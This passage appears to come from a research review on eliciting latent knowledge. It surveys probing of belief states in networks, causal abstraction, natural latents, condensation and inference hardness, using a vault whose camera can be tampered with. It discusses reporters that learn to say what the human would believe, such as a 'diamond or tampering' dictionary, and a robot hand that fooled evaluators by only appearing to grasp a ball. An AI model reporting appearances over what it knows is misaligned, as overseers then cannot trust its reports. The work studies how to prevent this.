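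Architecture made a large difference. Agarwal separates three abilities: adding up evidence, carrying a belief forward while the hidden state changes, and retrieving a stored hypothesis by its content. Transformers had all three. Mamba, a newer design for processing sequences, had the first two but did poorly at the third. LSTMs, an older design, had only the first, and plain feedforward networks of similar capacity had none. It is therefore too broad to conclude that neural networks in general do Bayesian inference, even on toy tasks.

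### Beliefs without a list of possible states

A posterior over hidden states requires a list of those states. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and they compare the network with the smallest one. If the beliefs about one list of states are a linear function of the beliefs about another, a linear probe will find both equally well, so probing can't resolve all of the ambiguity that the outputs leave about which states the network represents.

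Some processes cannot be generated by any hidden Markov model with finitely many states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on sequences of ordinary tokens from such processes. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate one of them, but no finite quantum system can generate another. For both, a short list of real numbers summarizes all the information that past tokens carry about future ones. Riechers and colleagues found that these numbers were a linear function of the activations in both transformers and LSTMs. The fit was poor in untrained networks.

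The networks run on ordinary computers and use no quantum physics. Their activations can take any real values, within machine precision, so they can store a vector that does not consist of probabilities for a fixed set of alternatives. A hidden Markov model could describe the same process, but only with infinitely many states. For someone building a reporter, this means the predictor's internal state may be an excellent summary for forecasting without being a set of probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, over any finite list of possibilities.

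### Does the network have separate variables?

A belief about one hidden state is much simpler than a Bayesian network with many nodes, which is useful because it breaks the world into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers do this too. They ran five hidden processes side by side, each emitting one of three or four symbols. The transformer received each combination of symbols as a single token, one of 432 possible, with no indication that the tokens had parts.

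Tracking one of these processes takes two dimensions, so tracking all five separately takes 10. Tracking them jointly, with a probability for each combination of their states, takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, close to the 10 needed for separate tracking. By the same measure, joint tracking would have needed 135. A larger network, with enough room for joint tracking, gave similar results. The directions for different processes were also nearly at right angles to each other, so a change in the belief about one process hardly affected the others.

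Tracking each part separately loses no information as long as the parts are independent given the tokens. Shai and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell which tokens are real should then link its beliefs about the five processes, because each token is informative about either all of them or none. The networks still learned to track the processes separately at first, within a few hundred training steps. They later added dimensions and recovered the lost information when there was a lot of noise, but kept tracking the processes separately to the end of training when there was little.

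The vault example shows what such a loss could mean. After *a*₀, with a diamond on the screen, robbery and camera tampering each have a probability of about one in nine thousand, and in the five-node network they always occur together. If an inspector then finds that someone has tampered with the camera, robbery is certain under the full network, but a predictor that stored only the two separate probabilities would still put it at about one in nine thousand. The link between the two events matters so rarely under *a*₀ that training on such runs would do little to correct this mistake. This is an extrapolation from the noise experiment, which involved no rare and dangerous events.

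In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) carried out the last step of the test, altering the beliefs. Their data came from two simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs about each agent almost perfectly (*R*² of at least 0.992). They then edited the activations for one sequence along the directions that encode the belief about one agent, replacing that belief with the one another sequence would have produced. Bayes' rule determines what the forecast should be after this change. On a scale where 0% means the edit had no effect and 100% means the new forecast was as accurate as the network's normal ones, the edits scored about 98%. Inserting a mixture of two beliefs gave forecasts between those for each belief alone.

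For these networks, there is good evidence of use as well as accuracy. However, Ehrlich and colleagues could steer the network effectively in this way for only some of the processes they tried. They also prove that any process with two streams of observations is equivalent to a pair of agents responding to each other. Such a process can therefore always be divided into parts in theory, but there may be several ways to divide it, and nobody yet knows which one a transformer will tend to learn.

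Separate tracking became less useful when the network could observe less. In a further experiment, a predictor that saw both agents' actions needed 8 dimensions to represent its beliefs exactly. With either agent's actions hidden, it needed about 22, because its beliefs about the two agents then depended on each other. The trained networks used 16 dimensions on average when both agents' actions were visible and 27 when one agent's were hidden, and the number rose in all ten comparisons. The vault's camera also misses much of what happens, so even if the world consists of separate things, an accurate predictor may not be able to keep its beliefs about them separate.

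### Do the probabilities fit together?

A neural network can learn individual tables correctly and still not draw the conclusions that follow from them. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) trained transformers on samples from Bayesian networks, each with 100 yes/no variables and randomly placed arrows. Each training sample listed only a few variables that were close together in the graph. They also kept the variables in 25 strongly related pairs from appearing in the same sample, and later asked the transformers for the probability of one variable in a pair given the other.

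The network could answer directly or first generate values for other variables. The second method relies on a rule of probability. If *B* carries all the influence between *A* and *C*, then

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

Suppose a model is trained on records that link the vault's actions to robberies, and others that link robberies to missing diamonds, but none that link actions to diamonds. Half of the runs use *a*₀ and half use *a*\*. If the model has learned no connection between actions and diamonds, its estimate of the chance of theft after *a*\* would be the overall theft rate, (0.1 + 0.95)/2, or about 0.53. If it first predicts whether there was a robbery, its estimate would be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

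Prystawski and colleagues found such a gap. For pairs that had appeared together in training, direct answers were almost exact, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004. For the separated pairs, answers that went through intermediate variables were significantly more accurate than direct ones. The network generated helpful intermediate variables without guidance, and in 70% of cases these blocked every other path of influence between the two variables. When the training samples grouped variables that were not neighbours in the graph, this happened in only 34% of cases, and intermediate steps no longer gave reliable answers.

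With the same weights, the network gives two different probabilities for the same event on the same evidence, whereas a coherent set of beliefs would give only one. A probe or a reporter that recovered the direct answer would understate what the network could work out in a few more steps. The experiment tested only outputs, so it does not show where in the network either answer comes from.

For large language models, much of the evidence about coherence comes from probes for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, which classified simple statements as true or false from a model's activations. The original statements contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probe had some training on other negated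 sentences. A method by Burns and colleagues, which looks for coherent answers without labels, was also fragile. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false in the activations can differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

These probe failures don't show whether a model lacks a coherent representation of truth or has one that the probe missed. The results also come from models several generations old. A model's beliefs can change through training or, within one conversation, as it reads new information. The Bayesian ideal for the second kind of change is conditioning. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein knew of no sophisticated attempt to test with probes whether models meet this ideal, and they left open whether a model must meet it to count as having beliefs.

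### Good forecasts without the underlying mechanics

Decoding and editing both start from the task the network learned in training. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead test how a trained network extrapolates when it learns a new task. In their method, called an inductive bias probe, they give the network a small amount of data for the new task and check whether it generalizes as it would if it relied on a particular model of the world.

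The main example Vafa and colleagues use is planetary motion. Kepler's laws describe the paths that planets follow, while Newton's mechanics explains these paths by forces and also applies to many other problems. A network that forecasts orbits accurately may have learned either the forces or some set of rules good enough for forecasting. If it has learned the forces, it should need only a few examples to extend them correctly to new cases. The networks in the study, which were trained on orbits, could forecast them but failed to apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks.

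Vafa and colleagues also found that networks trained on the board game Othello tended to generalize according to which moves were legal next. Such a network would tend to treat two boards alike if they had different pieces but the same legal moves. A network can store a distinction that a probe can recover, yet not rely on it when learning a new task from few examples. This finding therefore need not conflict with the 2024 experiment, in which a transformer kept belief states distinct even when their next-token forecasts were the same.

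The difference matters for ELK because training a reporter on a limited number of labelled cases is a new task of this kind. If the predictor's representations make it easiest to generalize according to what the camera will show next, the reporter may generalize that way too, even if the activations contain the diamond's true location. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their probe also performed better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depended on the underlying model. A probe like theirs could therefore be useful before anyone trains a reporter, at least for the parts of the world that people already understand.

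### When is a match informative?

All these experiments compare a network with a model that the experimenters have in mind. Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for the two to match. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a common language for research on the inner workings of neural networks, so that researchers offer more than plausible stories. An alignment map translates the network's activations into the variables of a simpler algorithm. To test the map, experimenters run the network on one input, replace the activations that stand for one variable with those from a second input, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's after the corresponding replacement.

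This test proves almost nothing if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with such maps, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak conditions, mainly that different inputs lead to different activations and that the activations can lead to every possible output. Roughly speaking, if the activations preserve the input, a sufficiently powerful map can recover it, run the algorithm itself, and output activations that produce the desired result. The match can therefore come from the map's computation rather than the network's.

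Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", where the right answer is Anna. They found maps under which untrained language models, with random weights, matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of replacements. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models in the Pythia series, which can't do the task.

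A powerful enough map could likewise "find" the five-node model of the vault in an untrained network that receives the first video and the action, and report a 95% probability of theft after *a*\*. The knowledge would then be in the map rather than the network. The same problem arises with a reporter that does its own reasoning.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activations but can't do much calculation. The general result then no longer applies. The belief-state experiments use only linear maps. The experimenters also predicted the shape from theory, and untrained or shuffled controls did not produce it. Ehrlich and colleagues further compared the effects of their edits with forecasts calculated from Bayes' rule. A match under all these conditions is much harder to get by accident.

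Linear probes assume that networks store information linearly, which can be wrong. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that perfectly predicts the process of two random bits and their comparison, yet its belief states are not a linear function of its activations. A linear probe would wrongly suggest that the belief states were missing. A linear map may therefore miss knowledge that a network has, while a more flexible map may appear to find knowledge that it lacks. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a map between these extremes. They did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so researchers may learn something from how complicated a map has to be, as well as from whether one exists.

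### From small networks to large ones

The small studies show that ordinary training can produce accurate beliefs about variables that the network never sees. A simple probe can read these beliefs, and for some processes experimenters can edit them with predictable effects. This makes ARC's imagined predictor less far-fetched than it looked in 2021. But the processes in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three kinds of token, while language models use vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens and describe a world with vastly more states than any network has dimensions. If a large model represents beliefs of this kind, it must compress them, and no one has established what information is lost.

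Shai and colleagues argued in 2026 that large models should be under extreme pressure to divide the world into parts, because otherwise they could not fit much of it into their activations. This is plausible, but a model could also save space by dropping the connections between parts, as the small networks did at first. Counting the dimensions a model uses would not easily show which it had done. Ehrlich and colleagues note that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, and their measure can't count such overlapping features.

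A greater obstacle is that all the belief-state experiments start from a known exact posterior, which is infeasible to calculate for natural language or video. Ehrlich and colleagues regard finding beliefs without the posterior as a label as the next step, and suggest methods that break activations down into a large set of recurring features. If such a method worked on the vault's predictor, the owner would still have to find out which of the features, if any, track the diamond.

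## Can the AI's variables be translated into a human's?

Finding the features that track the diamond is easy in the example with which Christiano and colleagues introduce translation, where the predictor has a node for every position in space. If there is exactly one diamond, the translator only has to add up the predictor's probabilities for the positions inside the vault:

$$P(\text{diamond in the vault})=\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{vault}}P(\text{diamond at }p)$$

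This short rule relies on a simplification. Christiano and colleagues note that one node would be too crude for a realistic human network, because there isn't always a single diamond whose location is unknown. If a robber brings a second diamond along, the sum gives the expected number of diamonds in the vault, and the owner can't tell from that whether the original is still there.

Nothing guarantees that a suitable rule exists in general. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't specify precisely what the translating functions should do, or even say why we should expect them to exist. Intuitively, they think each network predicts well because it corresponds in some real way to the world. A translation would go from the predictor's nodes to the world and from there to the human's nodes. A better philosophical account of this correspondence might help to solve ELK, but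 they aren't sure that anyone needs one. To refute a training method, they need only one case in which the right translation is obvious and the method fails to learn it. If a method passed every such case, they would look for a case in which the right translation isn't obvious.

### A huge network with a short description

In the Game of Life, the right translation is obvious but can be very long. Each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours, so each node has nine parents and a table with 2⁹ = 512 rows. Every cell uses the same table at every step, and three short rules can replace it. But following a block of 1,000 × 1,000 cells for 100 steps takes 100 million nodes.

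The people in ARC's example see only how many live cells each block contains. If five live cells seem to move from one block to the next, they infer that an object they call a D has crossed the border. They know a handful of such objects, and they put whatever confuses them into two further categories, "active" and "stable". Their rules involve chance. For instance, they expect an active region to emit a D on 2% of steps.

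A direct translator looks for the pattern of cells that makes up a D, which players of the game call a glider. A glider passes through four shapes and then reappears in its original shape, one cell further along the diagonal. The predictor has no rule for how a glider moves, but all of this follows from the rules for single cells.

The translator keeps the human's objects but not the human's probabilities. A predictor with the state of every cell could determine whether a particular active region was about to emit a D, so 2% could be right only as an average over many regions. "Active" is harder to translate than "D" because it covers anything people can't identify and corresponds to no single pattern of cells.

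For the glider, at least, the translation certainly exists, even if a penalty on the reporter's size would count against it.

### When the concepts themselves differ

A deep change in physics is the standard example of an ontology mismatch. People might think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or people might use today's particle physics while the AI describes everything as vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find such cases useful to think about but not very likely, and they expect them to be relatively easy to handle. Scientists could track how the new structures give rise to the old ones, and a suitable penalty might be enough to pick out the right translation.

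An AI might instead use concepts that are broader than any that people use. It could make long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without modeling what any individual believes or wants. If the AI also predicts what each person will say, these principles must still have consequences for individuals, so a translation should be possible. But for a question about one person's beliefs, it might be easier for a reporter to start from that person's predicted words, as a human simulator would.

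Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy structure that people might not recognize as concepts. A predictor's beliefs about the world could be mixed with its habits of reasoning, or it could work directly from a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but isn't organized into levels. They find it plausible that AI systems will mostly think in familiar terms, but they don't think anyone knows enough to be confident.

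People might still recognize the right translation by watching such a network at work. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the code of a simulation we live in, along with a program that turns it into a video of ourselves walking and talking. Discovering the code through science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching it to familiar things might take only a few years. Christiano and colleagues have no general description of how people would recognize the right match.

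One border case suggests what a good translation should preserve. The AI describes a room as fields that change constantly, and someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. Nothing in the AI's description has stayed the same, but it should answer yes, since for the human, the chair looks the same because it is the same chair. If someone had secretly replaced the chair with a lookalike, a plain yes would be wrong, because the likeness would come from somebody choosing a good copy.

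The other case involves a mistaken human concept. Ten people fall ill after a party, and their friends, who think that miasma (bad air) causes flu, ask an AI that knows about viruses whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues would want it to say yes, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people explain by miasma. If someone had instead poisoned the people on the guest list, the pattern might look the same, but the answer should be no. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy, and they wouldn't reject a training method for getting such a case wrong.

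### An honest translator with the wrong dictionary

Even if a good translation exists, training on human feedback may select a different one. Suppose training could produce only honest translators, each of which links human words to parts of the predictor's network and accurately reports what the network implies about those parts. Training would still have to choose the links. Speakers of either language can object to a mistake in a translation between two human languages, but here only the human grades the answers, and the predictor provides no check on whether a word is linked to the right part of its network.

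In the five-node vault, the right dictionary links "the diamond is there" to the node *D*. A wrong one links it to "*D* or *K*", which is true if the diamond is present or someone has tampered with the camera. Both dictionaries use the predictor's own nodes, and neither requires simulating a human. Suppose the owner labels runs of the routine action *a*₀ by what the video shows. The right dictionary disagrees with the labels in one run in 10,000, when there is both a robbery and tampering. The wrong dictionary always agrees with them, so the feedback favours it. After the unusual action *a*\*, with a diamond on the screen, a translator that uses the wrong dictionary reports a probability of 1 that the diamond is there.

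A large network may allow much stranger translations. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. A translator could work out what the human would say and then search for an interpretation of the predictor's network that makes it true, even if that interpretation had nothing to do with how the network makes its forecasts. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with very flexible alignment maps, which matched an algorithm even to untrained networks.

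More labels and a preference for simple dictionaries would eliminate many accidental matches, but not "*D* or *K*", which is simple and fits every label that the owner bases on the video. Feedback about the network itself might eliminate it. Researchers who study how networks work could label what particular parts represent, and a reporter could learn from those labels. This might be easier if they followed each part from the point in training when it first appeared. But the researchers would first need to be able to interpret a large network, and the reporter would copy their mistakes.

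### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that its own hidden variable is a function of another agent's, whatever variables the other agent uses. They assume that the two agents, here the owner and the predictor, divide some of their data into the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and assign the same probabilities to them. The agents may explain these observations with completely different hidden variables and may disagree about other data.

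A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that *X*₁ and *X*₂ be independent once we know Λ, so that Λ accounts for everything they have in common:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda)$$

Redundancy requires that each observation be enough to work out Λ on its own:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. We can estimate it precisely from any sizeable portion of the gas. Once we know it, the details of one portion give us almost no information about another portion some distance away.

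If the owner's variable is a natural latent, and the predictor's variable also mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, the theorem guarantees that the owner's variable is a function of the predictor's. ARC could not show that this kind of function exists. The predictor's variable may consist of many nodes and contain any amount of extra detail. It only has to account for what the two observations have in common, which includes the owner's variable because each observation alone determines it.

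A coin gives a numerical example. Someone chooses at random between a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time, then tosses the chosen coin in two batches of 100. Once we know the bias, the batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because we can guess the bias from whether a batch has more heads or more tails. The guess can be wrong only if the proportion of heads is at least 0.2 away from the true bias in the wrong direction. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such deviations, the probability of this is at most

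$$e^{-2\times100\times0.2^2}=e^{-8}\approx0.0003$$

A second agent might have no concept of bias and instead explain the batches by the metal in the coin, or by some long list of variables. If its variables made the batches independent but left each batch equally likely to have mostly heads or mostly tails, the two batches would have different majorities half the time. This actually happens in fewer than one pair in a thousand, so the second agent's variables must almost always determine which coin it is.

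Wentworth and Lorell state the approximate version in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has none. Let ε₁ measure how far the predictor's variable falls short of mediation, and let ε₂ be the most uncertainty about the owner's variable that remains after seeing either observation. The uncertainty that remains about the owner's variable, given the predictor's, is then at most

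$$\varepsilon_1+2\varepsilon_2$$

In the coin example, the uncertainty about the bias is one bit at first and at most about 0.0044 bits after one batch. If the second agent's variables mediate exactly, they therefore leave less than 0.009 bits. Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case. The bias can be anything between 0 and 1, each batch has 1,000 tosses, and the question is which side comes up more often. One batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair, so the bound is about 0.12 bits.

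They also prove that only natural latents come with such a guarantee. Suppose the two coins land heads 49% and 51% of the time. Guessing the coin from one batch of 100 flips then gives the wrong answer about 42% of the time, so redundancy fails. The second agent could use the complete record of the first batch as its hidden variable. The record is a mediator because it leaves nothing about the first batch uncertain. But it hardly helps identify the coin, so the bias is not a function of the second agent's variable.

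If both agents' variables are natural latents over the same observations, each is a function of the other, so they are the same variable under different labels. The values of a yes/no variable can be matched in only two ways, and one reliable example is enough to decide between them. Wentworth and Lorell see something similar in babies, who can learn a word from a handful of examples and so must already have picked out most of the things it might refer to.

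None of this gives the translation itself. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents.

### Is "the diamond is in the room" a natural latent?

Give the vault a second camera, and let the two pictures be *X*₁ and *X*₂. Suppose that both cameras send their pictures through the same computer, so that anyone who tampers with one feed tampers with both. The predictor's tables then give the following figures, in bits:

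| | Routine action *a*₀ | Unusual action *a*\* |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the diamond before seeing a picture | 0.469 | 0.286 |
| Uncertainty about the diamond after seeing one picture | 0.0015 | 0.286 |
| Dependence between the pictures that the diamond does not explain | 0.001 | 0.077 |

For *a*₀, the presence of the diamond is very nearly a natural latent. For *a*\*, redundancy fails almost completely because a picture removes less than a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty about the diamond. Mediation also holds less well, because the tampering makes the pictures agree even when the diamond is gone. The bound on the uncertainty left by the predictor's variables is 2 × 0.286, or about 0.57 bits. The bound is uninformative because it exceeds the total uncertainty about the diamond.

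The exact natural latent in this vault is "*D* or *K*", not *D* alone. We can tell from either picture whether it is true, and once we know that, the pictures contain no further information. A predictor could have this as its only hidden variable, forecast both pictures perfectly well, and contain no information about theft beyond what the action and the pictures provide. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation for whether there *appears* to be a diamond, which the owner can already see.

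The assumption of shared probabilities fails as well. For *a*\*, the owner gives a diamond on the screen a probability of 0.9001, and the predictor gives it 0.9905. They agree about *a*₀, so the theorem applies there. But *D* and "*D* or *K*" differ in only one of every 10,000 of those runs, so a guarantee that allows small errors can't distinguish them.

Other observations might help. Suppose a scale under the pedestal and an inspector who enters the vault would both reveal a theft, even after *a*\*. The presence of the diamond is then a natural latent over the scale's reading and the inspector's report. If the owner and the predictor assign the same probabilities to these two observations, and the predictor's variables make the observations independent, then those variables must determine whether the diamond is there. This is a reason to train a predictor to forecast many kinds of evidence.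 But if a plan would hide the theft from the scale and the inspector too, the natural latent would again be the appearance of a diamond.

A particular predictor may still have a variable that translates well without being a natural latent. The five-node predictor has a node for the diamond, and a reporter can read it as easily after *a*\* as after *a*₀. But the owner has no guarantee that every predictor with the same forecasts has an equivalent variable.

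### Translation by weighted sums

The owner and the predictor disagree about *a*\* because the owner is mistaken. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling such mistakes to make use of them. In an early experiment they describe, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. If the learning system had known that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, it could have concluded that they wanted grasping and ignored what the hand had actually done.

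In their theory, a human judges events by a set of features. Each feature ω has a true strength λ_ω and a strength ε_ω that the human believes it has after seeing the observations. The human values each feature by an amount *R*_ω. The true value of what happened and the human's rating of it are then

$$\text{value}=\sum_\omega\lambda_\omega R_\omega,\qquad \text{rating}=\sum_\omega\epsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

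An owner who watches the video believes either that the features "diamond in the vault" and "diamond on the screen" are both present or that neither is, apart from a chance of about one in nine thousand. The owner's ratings therefore reveal little more than the sum of the two values, and a learning system can't tell whether the owner wants the diamond or the picture. The difference matters because after *a*\* there is usually a picture without a diamond.

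The ambiguity disappears if the owner also rates an invented scene in which the camera is clearly pointing at a photograph. The owner then believes that only the picture is present, so the rating reveals the picture's value separately. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ratings determine the value of everything that can happen if the human's beliefs about the available observations linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur.

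This requires a model of the human's features, and nobody has a full list of them. Lang and Forré therefore allow a substitute model with different features if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows. They characterize such substitutes by a linear ontology translation, in which each human feature must be a weighted sum of the substitute's features, in a way compatible with what the human believes about each observation.

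The position grid allows a linear translation, because the probability that the diamond is in the vault is a sum over positions. The Game of Life doesn't allow one if the features are individual cells. Removing any one of a glider's five live cells destroys the pattern, so a glider's presence is not a sum of separate contributions from its cells. A model that already computes which patterns are present could have a feature for gliders, which would make the translation trivial. In principle, any translation becomes linear if there is a feature for every complete state of the world, but a block of 1,000 × 1,000 cells has 2^1,000,000 states.

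Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might provide suitable features. They point to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to map a language model's activations linearly to features that people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary, and it assumes that the human's features can be built from the AI's. Their theory explains how to learn from a mistaken evaluator when this assumption holds, but it gives no reason to expect the assumption to hold for a messy predictor.

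*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, a language model trained to predict the next token represents a linear mixture of the logarithms of hidden concepts' posterior probabilities. It assumes that these concepts generate the text, that the possible next tokens are varied enough, and that the preceding text leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. Someone would still have to separate the mixture into concepts. The vault also violates the last assumption, because after *a*\* the action and the video leave almost all of the original uncertainty about the diamond.

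### Many concepts at once

A natural latent must show up in every observation under consideration, but most facts affect only some of what a system observes. The diamond affects the camera and the scale, while a draught affects the thermometer and the door sensor. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with many hidden variables at once, each affecting its own set of observations. It addresses the worry, described in *A summary of condensation*, that there may be no single right way to divide a model of the world into concepts. Its main claim, stated informally in *Elementary condensation*, is that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will arrive at the same concepts.

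*Condensation and relevance* explains that condensation, like compression, aims for a short description of data, but also sorts the information into separate pieces so that a typical question needs only a few of them. With a compressed file, one usually has to unpack all of it to answer a question. If a predictor were organized by condensation, a reporter could answer a question about the diamond without reading the whole network.

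*Research directions in condensation* gives the example of a bag of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of rolls from two different dice, and each die contributes to many observations. The natural concepts here are the biases of the dice, although no single observation reveals any of them and no die affects every observation. The strict version of the theory requires that each shared variable can be recovered from any large enough part of the observations it affects, and that the variables satisfy an approximate independence condition. If different variables also affect sufficiently different sets of observations, the variables in any two such descriptions match one to one.

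Without that last requirement, the match is looser. Suppose a point moves one step left or right at random each second, and two people record its position at different times from each other. Their records don't correspond one to one, but each entry in one record is fairly predictable from a few entries in the other. For example, the position after 500 seconds typically varies by about 22 steps, but if we know the positions at 490 and 510 seconds, the remaining uncertainty is only about 2 steps. Likewise, a human concept might correspond to a few of the AI's variables rather than just one.

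Condensation places stronger requirements on the predictor than natural latents do. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows the predictor's variables to be arbitrarily disorganized, as long as they mediate between the two observations. For condensation, both agents must have well-organized descriptions of the same list of observations, with the same probabilities. Both theories compare finished sets of variables, so neither covers a system that creates new ones as it runs.

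Camera footage may not fit the strict version of condensation. *Research directions in condensation* considers a picture of a tree, with one variable for the tree's overall shape and others for its branches. If the tree is much larger than any branch, we can infer its shape without looking at a particular branch, and the variables separate cleanly. If they are closer in size, we lose some information about the tree when we don't see a branch. The post gives this as a reason to look for weaker conditions but leaves open how much two good descriptions of such a scene must have in common.

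## Does a system know everything that its network implies?

Natural latents and condensation describe beliefs that are already complete, and leave out the computation needed to reach them. A Bayesian network's tables and the observations together determine a posterior for every node, but a system has to calculate that posterior before it can use it. In the five-node vault this is quick, because each action leaves only sixteen combinations of values to consider. With 300 yes/no nodes there would be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A predictor could then have accurate tables that imply the diamond was stolen, but never work that out.

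### Two primes and their product

In a three-node network, *P* and *Q* each hold a prime number picked at random from the 25 primes below 100, and arrows run from both to *N*, which holds their product. Suppose we observe that *N* is 8051. Of the 625 equally likely pairs, only 83 × 97 and 97 × 83 give this product, so the posterior probability that the primes are 83 and 97 is 1. We can find them by dividing 8051 by each prime in ascending order, and we reach 83 on the 23rd division.

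Now let *P* and *Q* be random primes of 1,024 bits (binary digits) each, with a product of 2,048 bits. The rule for *N* is still multiplication, and the product still determines the two primes, because every whole number has only one prime factorization. But no known practical method finds them on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption depends on this.

A system with this network can still produce any number of examples by choosing primes and multiplying them, and it can check a proposed factor with a single division. Suppose the vault's door opens only for the smaller prime factor of a number printed on it. The predictor could correctly forecast whether any particular code would open the door, but it could not produce the code that works, even though its network also implies what that code is.

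Christiano and colleagues mention this asymmetry in a footnote. Sampling from a Bayesian network is easy, because a program can start at the top and choose each node's value given its parents. But conditioning on an observation may be very hard, because the program has to find the best explanation for it. The crudest method is to keep sampling and discard every sample that doesn't match the observation. For 8051 this takes about 312 tries on average, and for the 2,048-bit number it would never finish. Christiano and colleagues let readers imagine that the predictor lists every possible world, but say an approximate method would be more realistic.

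### What the hardness results establish

In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks*, Cooper (1990) proved that exact inference is NP-hard. A fast method for every Bayesian network would therefore also give fast methods for every problem in NP, a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it.

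The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find out whether any choice of values makes a formula true, where the formula joins yes/no variables with "and", "or" and "not". Each variable becomes a node with probability 1/2, and nodes below them evaluate the formula, ending in a node *F* for the whole formula. *F* has a probability above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always calculate that probability could solve every such puzzle.

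Even rough answers are hard to compute, as Dagum and Luby (1993) showed in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard*. Suppose a method could estimate any posterior probability to within 0.4. We condition on *F* being true and estimate the probability that the first variable is true. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability can't be zero, so any solvable puzzle has a solution in which this variable is true. If the estimate is lower, the true probability can't be one, so any solvable puzzle has a solution in which the variable is false. We fix the variable accordingly and go on to the next. At the end we have a solution if there is one. The same method would break the encryption, because each bit of the smaller prime has a posterior probability of exactly 0 or 1, so rounding the estimates would give the prime.

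Both theorems concern the worst case, so they make it very unlikely that one fast method works for every network, but a particular network may still be easy. In a chain of 300 yes/no nodes, where each depends only on the one before, a program can pass probabilities along the chain in about 1,200 multiplications. Researchers have decoded the belief states of hidden Markov models from transformers, but inference in those models is easy in the same way, so the experiments don't show what a trained transformer does when inference is hard. A problem can also be difficult in practice without being NP-hard. Factoring large numbers probably isn't NP-hard, but it is difficult enough that some encryption relies on it.

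The theorems are also less discouraging for ELK than they may seem, because a predictor has already done whatever inference its accurate forecasts required. The gap between what the network implies and what the system has calculated is probably widest for facts that the forecasts don't depend on.

### A trained shortcut

A system can train a second network to estimate the posterior instead of searching for an explanation each time. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later cases. An appendix to ARC's report makes the predictor more concrete with a variational autoencoder, which is a model of this type.

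Write *x* for the first video and the action, *y* for the second video, and *z* for a list of numbers that describes what is going on. The model has three parts. A forecaster gives a distribution *p*(*z* | *x*) over what will happen, and a decoder turns *z* into a distribution *p*(*y* | *z*) over videos. An encoder, which sees both videos and the action, gives a distribution *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*) over what did happen. Training raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual video:

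$$\log p(y\mid x)\ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(y\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

The first term on the right rewards the encoder for finding states that explain the video. The second penalizes departures from the forecast, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. ARC says it uses this standard bound, but its pseudocode draws *z* from the forecaster in the first term.

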